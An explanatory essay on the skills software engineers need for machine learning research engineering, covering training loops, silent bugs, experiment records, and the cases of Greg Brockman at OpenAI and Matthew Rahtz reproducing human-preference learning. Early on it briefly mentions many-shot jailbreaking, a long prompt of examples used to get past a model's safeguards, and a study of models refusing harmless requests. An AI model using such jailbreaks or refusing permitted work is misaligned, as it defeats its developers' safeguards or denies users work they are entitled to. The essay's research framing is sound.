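# Skill gaps software engineers face when moving into machine learning research engineering

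## What a research engineer does and how the work differs from ordinary software

A research engineer builds, runs and debugs machine learning experiments, and often helps design them. A machine learning system produces answers using a large set of numbers, which a training program adjusts until the answers improve, rather than rules written by an engineer. Researchers can't tell from the code how the finished system will behave, so they find out by experiment. AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, depends on this work as much as any other branch of the field does. Many research engineers started as software engineers.

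### An ordinary week

A typical project might start when a safety team suspects that training a chat model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it refuse harmless ones. The research engineer would turn this suspicion into an experiment: a few hundred refusals to train on, a list of harmless requests to test with, and a script that counts refusals before and after training. In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, the safety researchers Hughes and Perez list questions they ask themselves at this point, including what result they expect, whether learning it would be useful, and whether the experiment changes too many things at once. The first version of the code is usually rough. Perez spends about three quarters of his time on quick feasibility work, in notebooks that mix code with its output. He needed only about 50 lines to find out whether many-shot jailbreaking, which uses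 a very long prompt full of examples to get past a model's safeguards, was worth pursuing.

The runs start on Tuesday evening and continue overnight. On Wednesday morning the result looks wrong because the trained model refuses nothing, not even the dangerous requests. This could be a discovery, but it is more likely a mistake, and the engineer spends the day finding out. She prints some of the training examples, reads the model's replies one by one, and finds that the script sent the requests without the formatting this model needs around a user's message. A reader's comment under Hughes and Perez's post lists this as a common mistake, along with treating the first items of an unshuffled dataset as a random sample. On Thursday she repeats the runs. On Friday she shows the team a few plots and a page of notes, and they argue about what to run next.

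In about 2022, Nonlinear interviewed ten safety researchers about their days for *What is it like doing AI safety work*. William Saunders, then at OpenAI, had meetings three days a week and few on the other two. Some of his experiments needed data from human contractors, so he built the interface they worked in and its server, and watched for people who had misunderstood the task. In others, the data already existed and he changed algorithms and settings to improve performance. Alex Turner estimated that a day of empirical work included about six hours of coding, one of reading and one or two of conversation. Nonlinear cautions that the ten are not a random sample and that people who gave up are missing. AI coding tools have improved a great deal since the interviews, so those six hours of coding are probably spent differently now.

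### Software engineer, research engineer, research scientist

FAR.AI, a non-profit safety research institute, advertises all three kinds of job. The *Infrastructure Engineer* will manage the cluster of GPUs, the processors on which models train, and support whatever the researchers want to run there. This is ordinary software engineering, with researchers as the customers. The *Research Engineer* will write scalable implementations of machine learning algorithms and "use them to run scientific experiments". The *Research Scientist* will take ownership of research agendas.

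The line between engineer and scientist is blurry. FAR.AI calls both "Members of Technical Staff", names engineers as authors on papers and encourages them to propose new directions. Huyen's *Research scientist vs. research engineer* gives the usual rule of thumb, that scientists come up with original ideas and engineers set up and run the experiments for them, but adds that on some teams there is no difference. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, has advertised both a *Research Engineer* and a combined *Research Engineer/Scientist*. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, advises engineers not to rely on job titles, because the split between machine learning and engineering varies so much between organisations.

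*ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*, a 2018 career guide from 80,000 Hours, draws a more useful distinction between engineering jobs that need no machine learning experience and those in which the engineer must implement and debug machine learning algorithms. Debugging is the important part of this distinction, and understanding why requires some knowledge of what a training program does.

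### How a model is trained

PyTorch is a software library that machine learning researchers use widely. Its tutorial *Optimizing Model Parameters* trains a small network to sort pictures of clothing into ten types. Each picture is a grid of 28 by 28 brightness values. The program stores the pictures in tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. It processes the pictures in batches of 64, so a batch is a tensor of 64 × 28 × 28, or 50,176 numbers. The network's adjustable numbers, called weights, are also stored in tensors. This network has 669,706 weights, which is tiny by current standards.

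In simplified form, and following the pattern in Raschka's *A typical training loop in PyTorch*, the training program looks like this:

```
1  set_seed(0)
2  model, optimiser = new_network(), new_optimiser(rate=0.001)
3  for pictures, answers in batches(training_data, size=64):
4      outputs = model(pictures)
5      loss = loss_function(outputs, answers)
6      optimiser.clear_gradients()
7      loss.compute_gradients()
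8      optimiser.step()
9  save_checkpoint(model, optimiser)
```

Line 1 sets the seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the pictures. Line 2 creates the network with random weights and the optimiser, which will change those weights. Line 3 fetches the next batch and its correct answers, and lines 4 to 8 repeat for every batch.

Line 4 is the forward pass. The program combines the pictures with the weights, layer by layer, to produce ten scores for each picture, which it can convert into ten probabilities. Line 5 reduces these to one number, the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. For classification tasks, the usual loss is the average of −ln(p) over the batch, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct type. If p is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. An untrained network spreads its probability roughly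 evenly over the ten types, so p is about 0.1 and the loss should start near −ln(0.1), or 2.303. In the tutorial's sample run, the first loss is 2.298.

Line 7 is the backward pass, which computes a gradient for each weight: how much the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. Line 8 is the optimiser step. In its simplest form it applies one rule to every weight:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

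Line 2 sets the learning rate to 0.001, so a weight whose gradient is 2 goes down by 0.002. Line 6 has to clear the old gradients at each step because PyTorch adds each new gradient to the one already stored.

Line 9 saves a checkpoint, a file from which training can resume. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018) recommends storing the optimiser's internal state as well as the weights, and perhaps the latest loss and how far training had got. These additions often make the file two or three times as large as the model alone.

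One pass over the tutorial's 60,000 training pictures takes 938 batches. The network correctly classified 43.1% of a separate set of test pictures after the first pass and 70.3% after the tenth. The training run, one complete execution of the program, took 71 seconds, while the largest runs last months. Repeating a run with the same seed should reproduce it exactly, but PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018) does not guarantee this across different machines or versions of the library.

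In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards rather than by comparing its outputs with correct answers. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* describes an agent that acts in an environment. The environment could be a video game, a robot's surroundings, or, for a language model, a mathematics problem and a program that checks the solution. The agent picks each action using a rule called the policy, which in modern work is a neural network. The environment returns a reward, a number for how well things are going, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the average total reward per attempt. It does this in practice by making actions that led to high reward more probable. Because the agent's actions produce the training data, a fault in the policy also changes the data it later learns from.

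### Three differences from ordinary software

The training program can be compared with a web service that calculates prices for an online shop. The shop's engineers have unit tests, small programs that call one piece of the code and check the answer. One test checks that a $100 basket with 20% tax comes to $120. If the service returns $102, the test fails within seconds and keeps failing until someone fixes the code.

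**The correct output is not known beforehand.** No such test exists for the tutorial's 70.3%. A program without mistakes might have reached 74% with the same settings, and nobody can calculate the right figure in advance, because engineers run the program to find it. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, says this makes such code hard to test, however good the model is. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) reports the same problem in the underlying libraries, where faults that cause no crash "lack universal correctness criteria" because what counts as correct depends on the function, the data and how a program calls it.

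Engineers have partial substitutes. Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) recommends checking that the first loss matches the value theory predicts, such as the 2.303 above, training on a handful of examples to confirm that the network can learn them perfectly, and blanking out all the inputs to confirm that the results get worse. If a program fails any of these checks, something is wrong, or at least odd, but it can pass them all and still contain a serious mistake.

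**A broken program can still improve.** If line 6 is deleted from the loop above, no error message appears. Every step then follows the sum of all the gradients since the start, yet the loss may well still fall. Karpathy gives an example involving mirrored pictures, which engineers often add to the training data. If the engineer forgets to swap the labels "left" and "right" for the mirrored copies, the network can learn to detect which pictures are mirrored and reverse its answer for those, and so still perform rather well. Because training adjusts every weight to lower the loss, it can partly compensate for the engineer's mistake. Ordinary software doesn't do this; a tax program given the wrong rate will keep applying it.

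A rising score is therefore weak evidence that the code is right. A flat score is also hard to interpret. According to OpenAI's *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, a broken reinforcement learning program usually appears to run fine, except that the agent never learns the task, which also happens when the code is right but the task is too hard.

Unit tests can still be useful in this work. Gwardys built a library of 18 automatic checks that need only a model and one batch of data, and typically finish in about a second. It caught 78% of the faults he planted in kinds of model he had not used to tune it. But of 28 real bugs that other researchers had collected from the programming forum Stack Overflow and reproduced, only 3 were of a kind that any check on a model before training could catch. The planted faults were all in the model or its training step, while many real ones evidently are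 not.

**Feedback can take hours or days.** Suppose an engineer has ten possible explanations for a bad result. If each takes 30 seconds to test, as it might for the web service, she can test them all in five minutes. If each needs an overnight run and she has hardware for only one run at a time, she needs ten nights. Winter (2021), in *My Reinforcement Learning Learnings*, reports spending over a month on one severe loss of performance before tracing it to a single input that the program had not rescaled to match the others. Hughes and Perez warn that one bug in shared code can mean re-running days or weeks of experiments. Saunders, who did both kinds of work, told Nonlinear that he liked pure coding tasks, where he could build something and see whether it worked, and found the feedback from machine learning experiments less satisfying.

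The wait between experiments varies a good deal by field. A mentor of researchers who study the inner workings of models replied to Hughes and Perez that these researchers often run experiments only minutes or even seconds apart. Engineers in other fields can shorten the wait by trying a small model first, though some faults appear only at full size.

### The question for a software engineer

In *Concerns about AI safety career change*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone considering the move asked what engineers at safety organisations do and how much machine learning theory a newcomer should learn beforehand. The answer to the second question depends on what the newcomer can already do. An experienced software engineer can structure a large program, review a colleague's code, write tests, trace a fault to its source and keep a cluster of machines running. The skill gap depends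 on which of these abilities work just as well when nobody knows the right answer in advance, which must be applied differently to programs that improve despite bugs and take all night to give a result, and what the job requires that building software doesn't teach.

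## Greg Brockman's move from infrastructure to machine learning at OpenAI

Greg Brockman had nearly all of these software skills when he co-founded OpenAI in 2015. He had been the first chief technology officer of Stripe, a payments company, and he recalls in *My path to OpenAI* that he helped it grow from 4 people to 250. He also badly wanted to become a machine learning expert, but three years later he had made little progress. In 2019 he published an essay explaining why and describing the nine months in which that changed.

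The essay is dated. GPT-1, the model he learned on, is tiny by current standards, and an AI coding agent can now write the code that took him several days. But few people as senior as Brockman, who was OpenAI's president by the time of Goldman's *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (2025), have described being bad at something in such detail.

Brockman writes in *How I became a machine learning practitioner* that he put off learning machine learning for years because his software skills were always in demand. About a quarter of OpenAI's team used mainly software skills, a quarter used mainly machine learning skills, and half used a mixture, and nobody needed him to change groups.

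### What carried over

In late 2016 OpenAI chose Dota 2, a computer game between two teams of five, as a test for reinforcement learning, partly for engineering reasons. In Y Combinator's podcast interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), Brockman explains that the team went down a list of popular games and rejected the first, League of Legends, because it didn't run on Linux and had no way for a program to play it. Dota 2 had both, but it was designed for people playing at a screen, and the team wanted to run it many times over on rented machines. Brockman's job was to turn it into something researchers could use.

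Dota runs bots written in Lua, a small scripting language, in a sandbox that cuts them off from other programs. Brockman found a way out of the sandbox and loaded a server into the running game, so that a program on another machine could start matches and send moves. At every step the game sent out whatever had changed, and his code rebuilt the full state in Python, the language the researchers used. On top of this he built a Python library in the style of OpenAI Gym, a standard format for reinforcement learning environments. A researcher's program could pass in an action and get back what the player would now see, so most of the team never had to deal with the code that connected to the game.

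Brockman also moved an existing hand-written bot from Lua to Python. He renamed the files, commented out all the code, and restored one function at a time as Python raised exceptions for the missing ones. He told Y Combinator that he didn't need to understand the game's logic to do this. The method worked because of those exceptions, and training programs often don't give that kind of feedback.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits the server design with significantly improving researchers' productivity. Szymon Sidor, a research scientist on the project, told Y Combinator that the work outsiders would call machine learning science took perhaps a few person-weeks, and that nearly all the remaining effort went into engineering.

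### Hard problems that nobody needed to solve

Even so, Brockman felt "half blind". At Stripe he could fix a problem in whichever part of the system was easiest to change. On Dota he could change only the software, so he sometimes worked on hard problems "that could be avoided by just doing the machine learning slightly differently". He gives no example, but the project's records contain a good candidate.

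Dota runs at 30 frames a second, so a bot that acts on every frame makes 81,000 decisions in a 45-minute game. For each one, the system has to export the game state, send it over a network and run the model. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the team had the agent act on every fourth frame, which reduced the number of decisions to 20,250. They did this partly for speed and partly to bring the agent's reactions closer to a human's. They also let the agent choose which of the four frames to act on, in case timing mattered, but it never learned to use the option. An engineer told that the system was too slow would probably have sped up the export or added machines. A profiler would not have led them to the team's choices, since it only measures where a program spends its time.

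A second case comes from August 2017, when the team took a one-on-one version of the bot to the game's world championship. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that three hours before a match with a top professional, the team noticed that the newest bot seemed to take needless damage in the opening. They wrote code to run Monday's bot for the opening and then switch to the new one, and finished with twenty minutes to spare. Meanwhile, the new bot kept training against itself. It had been taking damage to bait opponents into attacking, and after a few more hours of training it learned to counter the trick and stopped using it. The switching code was a sensible precaution, since nobody knew whether training would fix the fault in time, but someone who understood only the software would not have known that more training could fix it.

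### The attempt at behavioural cloning

By July 2017 the infrastructure was stable, and Brockman took on a machine learning project in behavioural cloning, which trains a network to imitate recorded behaviour. This works like the clothing classifier, except that the inputs are game situations instead of pictures and the correct answer is the human's next action.

The game's publisher released recordings of a million or more matches a day and deleted them after two weeks. Downloading them all came to about two terabytes a day, so the team kept only the expert games and had 5.8 million of them by August. After about a month, Brockman's bot could run to the middle of the map and do some "creep blocking", standing in front of its own side's soldiers to slow them down. Sometimes it zigzagged in front of soldiers who weren't there. Brockman told Y Combinator that such a system learns to imitate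 what it sees rather than the intent behind it.

What wore him down was the workflow. Brockman was often unsure which code a given experiment had used. He would need to compare a result with last week's and find that he hadn't archived it properly. And he kept finding small bugs that had been corrupting his results all along. Colleagues remarked how hard cloning from human data is, and he always replied that the trouble probably said more about him than about the problem. With bugs still turning up, nobody could really tell. (Matthew Rahtz, who took eight months to reproduce one paper, had similar trouble.)

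His colleague Jie Tang started from the cloned bot and used reinforcement learning to improve its creep blocking. In the podcast that November, Brockman presented this as his one machine learning contribution and a success. The 2019 essay adds that Tang soon got better results without Brockman's code, and Brockman writes, "I had nothing to show for my efforts." Brockman never tried machine learning on Dota again. The two accounts don't contradict each other, but the podcast version comes across as a success because it ends earlier.

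### What an experiment record contains

The first two of Brockman's complaints have a known remedy, which is to save enough about every run that someone could repeat it or compare against it later. For one of his cloning runs, a record might have looked like this (the details are invented):

| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Commit, the identifier of a saved version of the code | 3f9c2e1, plus a copy of any unsaved edits |
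| Configuration | learning rate 0.0003, batch size 512, opening minute only |
| Seed | 7 |
| Data version | expert games of 1–30 June, filter 4, with a checksum that changes if the files do |
| Outputs | loss at every step, final checkpoint, 20 recorded games |

Version control, a software engineer's first thought, covers only the first row, and only if the engineer commits before every run. People doing quick experiments tend to edit a file, start a run and edit the file again, so no commit matches the code that ran. They also type settings on the command line, where version control doesn't record them. The data is too big for the code repository, and in this case the publisher was deleting the originals. If Brockman fixed a bug in the replay filter on Wednesday, Tuesday's and Thursday's runs used different data even if the training code was identical. Version control also keeps no list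 of runs, so even with a perfect history of the code, he couldn't tell which version produced Tuesday's graph.

The seed matters because runs differ by chance. The Dota team rated its bots on a scale where random play scores 0, a hand-written bot about 105 and the version that beat the world champions 254. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, four runs with identical settings varied by about 2 points. If one run beats another by 1 point, the change being tested may have had no effect. The record also needs the versions of everything the run depended on, including the game. When the publisher updated Dota, the team had to adapt old bots to the new version, because bots already trained on that version had an advantage.

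Brockman learned why researchers keep numbered copies of an experiment's file, each slightly different from the last. New engineers at OpenAI found this baffling, since version control is meant to avoid such copies. But Brockman told Y Combinator that when a new idea fails, you want to run the old version beside it to see whether the idea is bad or you have broken something. Researchers do need this comparison, but it doesn't strictly require numbered copies, since Git, the usual version control program, can keep two versions open in separate folders.

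All of this should be easy for someone who has run a payments system, where engineers log every release. The tools are much the same, but engineers have to get into the habit of keeping old results for comparison. Once a new release of a web service works, few people care how the old one performed. In research, the old result is the baseline, the result without the change under test, and the new result is hard to interpret without it.

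### Three months of study and a cache

OpenAI's Dota team lost two matches at the 2018 championship, but its measurements suggested that the bot mostly needed more training. That left Brockman with less to do, and in November he set aside three months to build a chatbot. Progress was slow, which this time he had expected. He worked through the language parts of a curriculum OpenAI had written for its Fellows programme, training two kinds of language model himself and reading papers line by line.

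Then he trained GPT-1 further on conversations and added simple code to make it produce replies. Long replies were so slow that, as he puts it, "my frustration overwhelmed my fear", and he made his first substantial change to someone else's machine learning code by adding a cache.

A model like GPT-1 writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. In the simplest version, the program runs the whole text so far through the model, picks the next token, adds it to the end and repeats with the longer text. Each layer of the model turns every token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To process the newest token, the layer compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far. The better a key matches, the more of its token's value goes into the result. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so adding a new one at the end leaves the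 earlier keys and values unchanged. The cache stores them, so the program only has to run the new token through the model.

For a text of 1,000 tokens, the simple version processes one token at the first step, two at the second, and so on:

1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 = 500,500

With a cache, the total is 1,000. GPT-1 could not handle a text that long, since Hugging Face's *OpenAI GPT 1* gives its training sequences as 512 tokens. At that length, the totals are 131,328 without a cache and 512 with one.

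The cache saves much less time than these counts suggest, because the new token's query must still be compared with every stored key, and a processor can recompute many tokens at once. In *Coding the KV Cache in LLMs*, Raschka timed a small model writing 200 tokens after a four-token prompt. The cache cut the token computations about a hundredfold but made the program only about five times faster on a CPU. On a GPU, the gain disappeared because the model was so small. Brockman gives no timings for his own version.

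The cache has to go inside the model, where the data worth storing is computed, although an engineer used to web services might expect to put it in front and leave the inside alone. Each of GPT-1's 12 layers computes its own keys and values from the output of the layer below, so each needs its own store. In Raschka's code, the attention step has to read from the store and add to it, and every layer has to pass along the instruction to use it. The model also needs a counter for the new token's position, or it will treat every new token as the first. The program that generates the text must send in only the newest token, and must empty the stores before starting another text. If the stores aren't emptied, the model attends to keys and values left over from the previous text and writes incoherently, with no error message.

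Brockman threw away several attempts because they grew too complicated to hold in his head. A few days later one worked, and he understood how the whole model fitted together, which he would previously have thought impossible.

The task was probably also a lucky choice. Making a slow program faster without changing what it does is familiar work for an infrastructure engineer, and unlike most machine learning code, it has a known right answer. Raschka checked his cache by confirming that the slow and fast versions produced exactly the same text. Brockman could have run such a check in minutes, but he had nothing comparable to check against in the cloning project. Writing a cache by hand may be a good way for an engineer to start learning an unfamiliar model, even though text-generation libraries now include one.

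### Being a beginner again

Brockman says his biggest obstacle was his unwillingness to become a beginner again. This is believable, because he was a well-known engineer surrounded by experts, and he admits that during the Dota project he was too timid to make real changes to other people's models. He also credits a new relationship with someone who made him feel it was all right to fail.

But his situation changed along with his attitude, and his account doesn't show which change mattered more. In 2017 he had about a month, within a project that had a public deadline, while in 2018 he had three months and chose his own project. If he'd had three months the first time, he might have got through it without changing his attitude.

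In *#define AI Engineer* (2025), a conversation with swyx and Huang, Brockman describes an early OpenAI project on which engineers wrote the code and researchers disputed every line. Engineers expect to ignore whatever lies behind an agreed interface, but researchers feel responsible for all of the code because they know that a bug anywhere may show up only as slightly worse results. Brockman took over the work and began bringing about five ideas at a time. When a researcher told him that four were bad, that was the feedback he wanted. He advises newcomers to assume that they are missing something until they understand why the code is as it is, and only then to change the architecture.

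### Whether a few months are enough

The essay's most quoted claim is that software engineers with solid linear algebra and probability can become machine learning engineers after "just a few months of self study". Brockman bases this on OpenAI's Fellows and Scholars programmes, but doesn't say how many people took part or succeeded. Both programmes chose participants from applicants. The essay is partly a recruitment advertisement, since it ends by inviting great software engineers to apply to OpenAI.

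Brockman's case doesn't show that a beginner needs only months. He had taken university mathematics courses while still at school. Before OpenAI existed, he had also read a textbook on neural networks and entered competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine learning contests, where he briefly led his first one. He then spent three years among researchers. During the three months of study he had a secure, paid job at a company he had co-founded, and afterwards Ilya Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, two of OpenAI's leading researchers, agreed to advise him. VentureBeat's *Acquiring AI expertise is both a technical and emotional journey* pointed out that an average business offers nothing like this. Brockman says, though, that he could not have made much use of the experts before those three months. At the end of them, he said he was only starting to feel competent and still wanted practice at basics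 such as setting a learning rate schedule.

The mathematics condition also excludes many people. Cai and Guo (2019), in *Software Developers Learning Machine Learning*, surveyed visitors to the website of a machine learning library for web browsers, most of them software developers. Of the 232 who described what had held them back, 42% named weak conceptual or mathematical understanding, and 25% named mathematics specifically. These were volunteers describing their own weaknesses, and most were not trying to become research engineers. Still, a good programmer evidently can't be assumed to have "solid fundamentals."

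Modern Descartes' *My Path to Machine Learning* (2017) describes a similar move by an engineer without Brockman's position. He left a backend software job in May 2016, studied full time, and built a small Go-playing program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaGo. DeepMind and Facebook turned him down, but by the following March he had a machine learning job at Verily, a sister company of Google. Those months were enough to get him hired, but after a week at OpenAI as a candidate, he thought he would need a thick textbook and "another year or two of practical experience" before he might begin to understand the subject.

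Brockman's account is also limited because he succeeded, and people who give up after three months rarely write about it. Better evidence would count everyone who starts, as a course can by surveying its participants before and after. The closest Brockman comes is in *It's time to become an ML engineer*, from 2022, where he puts the success rate of engineers entering the field at about "50-50" and says that this kind of technical humility matters most to the outcome. He doesn't define success or say how many engineers he had in mind. If he was thinking mainly of people OpenAI had already hired, the rate among everyone who tries is probably lower.

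## Matthew Rahtz's eight months reproducing one paper

Brockman writes that small bugs kept corrupting his cloning results, but he doesn't describe them. Matthew Rahtz describes his own bugs in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), an essay about rebuilding a published system as a side project. He expected the project to take three months, which he thought was pessimistic, but it took about eight.

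Rahtz was a capable programmer who had done machine learning projects before, but he doesn't describe a career in software. He ran part of the work on his university's computers, and *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* by Rahtz, Fang and colleagues (2019) lists him at an institute of neuroinformatics in Zürich. His case is therefore better evidence about good programmers in general than about people with years of experience running large systems.

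### The system he rebuilt

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents using human judgements instead of giving them a score to maximise. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presents this as a step towards safe AI, because a hand-written goal that is slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour. OpenAI later used versions of the method to train ChatGPT.

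The system has two training loops, which run at the same time. In one, a network called the reward predictor learns which clip the person will pick. It gives every moment of a clip a predicted reward and adds these up. If the totals for clips A and B are R_A and R_B, then

probability that the person prefers A = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

The loss is −ln of the probability given to the person's actual choice, as in the clothing classifier. In the other loop, the policy plays the game and learns to maximize predicted reward. The clips come from the policy's play and the rewards come from the predictor, so a fault in either loop spreads to the other.

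Rahtz reached the three milestones he lists with his published code, *learning from human preferences*: moving a dot to the middle of a square, playing Pong, and keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro. For the first two, a program replaced the human judge and chose whichever clip had the higher true score. He left out several features of the original and didn't attempt its robotics tasks or its other five games.

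Rahtz spent a small part of the time writing the code. Getting it to work on the dot task, which he had designed to be easy, took four times as long as writing the first version. OpenAI's release of the system has fewer than 1,000 lines of Python, not counting the agents. Rahtz spent about $850 on computing. Christiano and colleagues put the computing for one Atari game at about $25, so the same money would have paid for about 34 such runs.

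### Two months on one bug

When Rahtz finished the first version, training didn't work. He had many ideas about why, but finding the actual reason took him a couple of months.

The trouble was normalisation, which means rescaling numbers to a standard range, usually with an average of zero and a fixed spread. Pixel values commonly run from 0 to 255, and networks tend to train badly on inputs that large. Both loops used the game's frames, but Rahtz had normalised them only for the policy and forgotten the reward predictor. He had also normalised the predicted rewards incorrectly before passing them to the policy.

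The natural thing to check was the predictor's accuracy, the share of pairs for which it picked the right clip, and this was fine. But accuracy can be fine even when the rewards are the wrong size. Suppose the predictor gives three moments of clip A rewards of 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2, and gives three moments of clip B 10.0 each. The totals are 30.3 and 30.0, so it picks A, with a probability of 57%. If every reward were 10 lower, the totals would be 0.3 and 0, and the choice and the probability would be the same. If every reward were a hundred times larger, it would still pick A. The policy, however, learns from the rewards themselves, and rewards of the wrong size can ruin its training, so Christiano and colleagues normalise them. A fault in that step can't show up in the accuracy, because the accuracy depends only on the rewards before normalisation.

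Rahtz found the cause almost by accident. When he tried using the difference between successive frames as the input, everything worked much better. He was tempted to keep the change and move on, but he couldn't see why it should matter so much when the only thing moving was a dot. Then he realised that subtracting one frame from the next removes the background. If a background pixel has a brightness of 150 in both frames, the difference is 0, so the network gets zeros nearly everywhere instead of thousands of large, identical numbers. That suggested the size of the raw numbers was the problem.

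It would have hidden the fault here to keep a change that helped and move on, as is reasonable in most software work. Rahtz advises treating confusion as a signal and always following it up, though he himself missed a multithreading bug for several months because he ignored a slow, unexplained fall in frames processed per second. An infrastructure engineer might well have caught that bug sooner, because Rahtz's list of things to measure (queue speeds, database size, memory use, the time each step takes) is close to what engineers already monitor on a web service.

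During a final tidy-up, Rahtz found another mistake. The predictor used dropout, which switches off a random part of a network at each training step so that it can't rely too heavily on any one part. Two copies of the network with the same weights processed the two clips, but each copy switched off a different part, so identical clips could get different scores. Rahtz made both copies switch off the same part, and training stopped working, although the predictor's accuracy looked the same. He doesn't explain why. Perhaps he had chosen his other settings with the mistake in place, and they suited only the faulty version. A correct fix can make a training program work worse, which software engineers usually don't expect.

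### When to stop trying things

In his earlier programming, Rahtz could test an idea so quickly that it wasn't worth spending 15 minutes listing every possible cause of a problem first. He kept the habit of testing ideas right away when runs took ten hours, and he could spend a week guessing, starting a run and finding the next morning that it had failed.

Suppose there are five possible causes, all equally likely, and one of them is right. Testing them one at a time takes between one and five tests, or three on average. Now suppose that an hour spent going over the existing results would raise one cause to 60% and leave the other four at 10% each. Starting with the favourite, the average becomes

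0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 2 tests

| | Each test takes 30 seconds | Each test takes 10 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test straight away | 1.5 minutes | 30 hours |
| Think for an hour first | 61 minutes | 21 hours |

In this example an hour's thought saves one test, so it saves time only if a test takes more than an hour. The calculation also overstates how well guessing works, because it assumes that the right cause is on the list. For two months Rahtz apparently didn't have the right cause on his, and after five overnight runs testing five wrong causes he would have needed another list.

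Rahtz could have run all five tests at once, at about $5 each for a game like Pong. A laboratory with a large cluster can run more tests at once than he could. But he warns that someone who tries things too quickly may never work out what evidence they need. He considers the switch to "experimenting a little and thinking a lot" a turning point, and he sometimes went several days without starting a run.

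Thinking over several weeks required a much more detailed work log, since without one he forgot what he had tried and went round in circles. The log had four parts, shown here with invented entries:

- **The output he was working on:** get the dot to the middle using the program's preferences.
- **Thinking out loud:** frame differences help a lot, but why, if only the dot moves?
- **Runs in progress, with the question each should answer:** run 41, does dividing the pixels by 255 help as much as frame differences?
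- **Results, grouped by type of run:** dot task, run 40, accuracy unchanged but the dot now reaches the middle.

This is different from the experiment record that Brockman lacked. FloydHub, one of the cloud services Rahtz used, automatically saved the code, command and output of every run, but not his reasons for starting it. By the end he was writing down nearly everything he thought. This took a lot of time, but some bugs only made sense when he compared notes written days or weeks apart.

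He also began trying to predict failures before starting a run by asking himself how surprised he would be if it failed. If the answer was "not very", he imagined that it had already failed, asked what had probably gone wrong, fixed that and repeated the process. He suggests allowing a good five minutes for this. For ten-hour runs, the check makes up for the time it takes if it saves even one run in 120.

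### Probe environments

Engineers can find some faults without a ten-hour run. In a guide to debugging reinforcement learning, Andy Jones recommends probe environments, which are tasks so small that the engineer knows exactly what a working agent should learn. *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, part of the documentation for the AgileRL software library, recommends Jones's guide and supplies a ready-made set of these environments.

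Besides the policy, many agents have a value network, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Later rewards usually count for less, so the program multiplies them by a discount, here 0.9, for each step of delay. The five basic probes look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| Task | What a working agent learns | Where to look if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One observation, and the reward is always 1 | Value of 1 | The value network's loss |
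| Two observations, one worth 1 and the other −1 | Values of 1 and −1 | How the value network learns from what it observes |
| Two steps, with a reward of 1 at the end | Value of 0.9, then 1 | Discounting |
| One observation and two actions, only one of which pays | To take the action that pays | The policy's loss or its updates |
| Two observations, each with a different action that pays | To match the action to the observation | How the parts work together, batching, or settings |

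Each task adds very little to the ones before it, so if an agent passes the first two and fails the third, the fault is probably in how it handles later rewards. The wrong value may narrow the fault down further. In the third task, the reward is 0 at the first step and 1 at the second, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the value of the first step should be 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the agent gives 1, the program is probably not applying the discount, and if it gives 0, the program is probably ignoring everything after the current step.

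A probe is close to a unit test because the right answer is known. AgileRL's examples mostly use 1,000 to 3,000 learning steps per probe, while Rahtz's published commands run the dot task for 150,000 game steps and Pong for 20 million.

These probes would not have found Rahtz's bug directly, because they test an agent whose rewards come from the environment, and his bug was in the reward predictor. But if his agent had passed them, he would have had good reason to suspect the predictor. He could then have compared its rewards with the true ones, which he had because a program was using them to choose between clips. His published code includes an option to train on the original rewards, which separates the two loops in much the same way. Isolating a component is an ordinary debugging technique, but the engineer has to learn which parts a learning system has and what each should produce when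 it works.

### One run in three

Near the end, when Rahtz thought everything basically worked, he started writing end-to-end tests, as a careful software engineer would, but he couldn't get even the dot task to train. He then started three copies of the run that had originally worked, and only one succeeded.

This casts doubt on much of what he had learned from single runs. If a correct program succeeds one time in three, three runs in a row will all fail about 30% of the time. He doesn't say how often he ran the corrected dropout code, so bad luck could explain some or all of that failure too. (How many runs a fair comparison needs is a statistical question, which comes up again with the random rewards that appeared to improve a model.)

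The problem wasn't limited to his code. In 2019, Rahtz and colleagues tried learning from preferences on a simple moon-landing game, as a comparison for their own method, and it again succeeded in one run out of three. In the other two, the agent never produced clips that would have let the person steer it towards landing, so it learned only to hover. An agent's early luck affects what it sees next, and so what it can learn. *Unpacking Performance Variability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that results often vary significantly even with identical settings, and investigates this explanation with agents trained on eight Atari games.

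Published graphs can make training look steadier than it is. Christiano and colleagues averaged three runs for each curve on the Atari games and five on the robotics tasks, but showed only one run where real people gave the feedback. They acknowledge that training with learned rewards tends to be less stable. By 2022 Rahtz was at DeepMind. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) evaluated their method 15 times in each version of the task, using three separately trained reward predictors, and reported the median and the middle half of the results.

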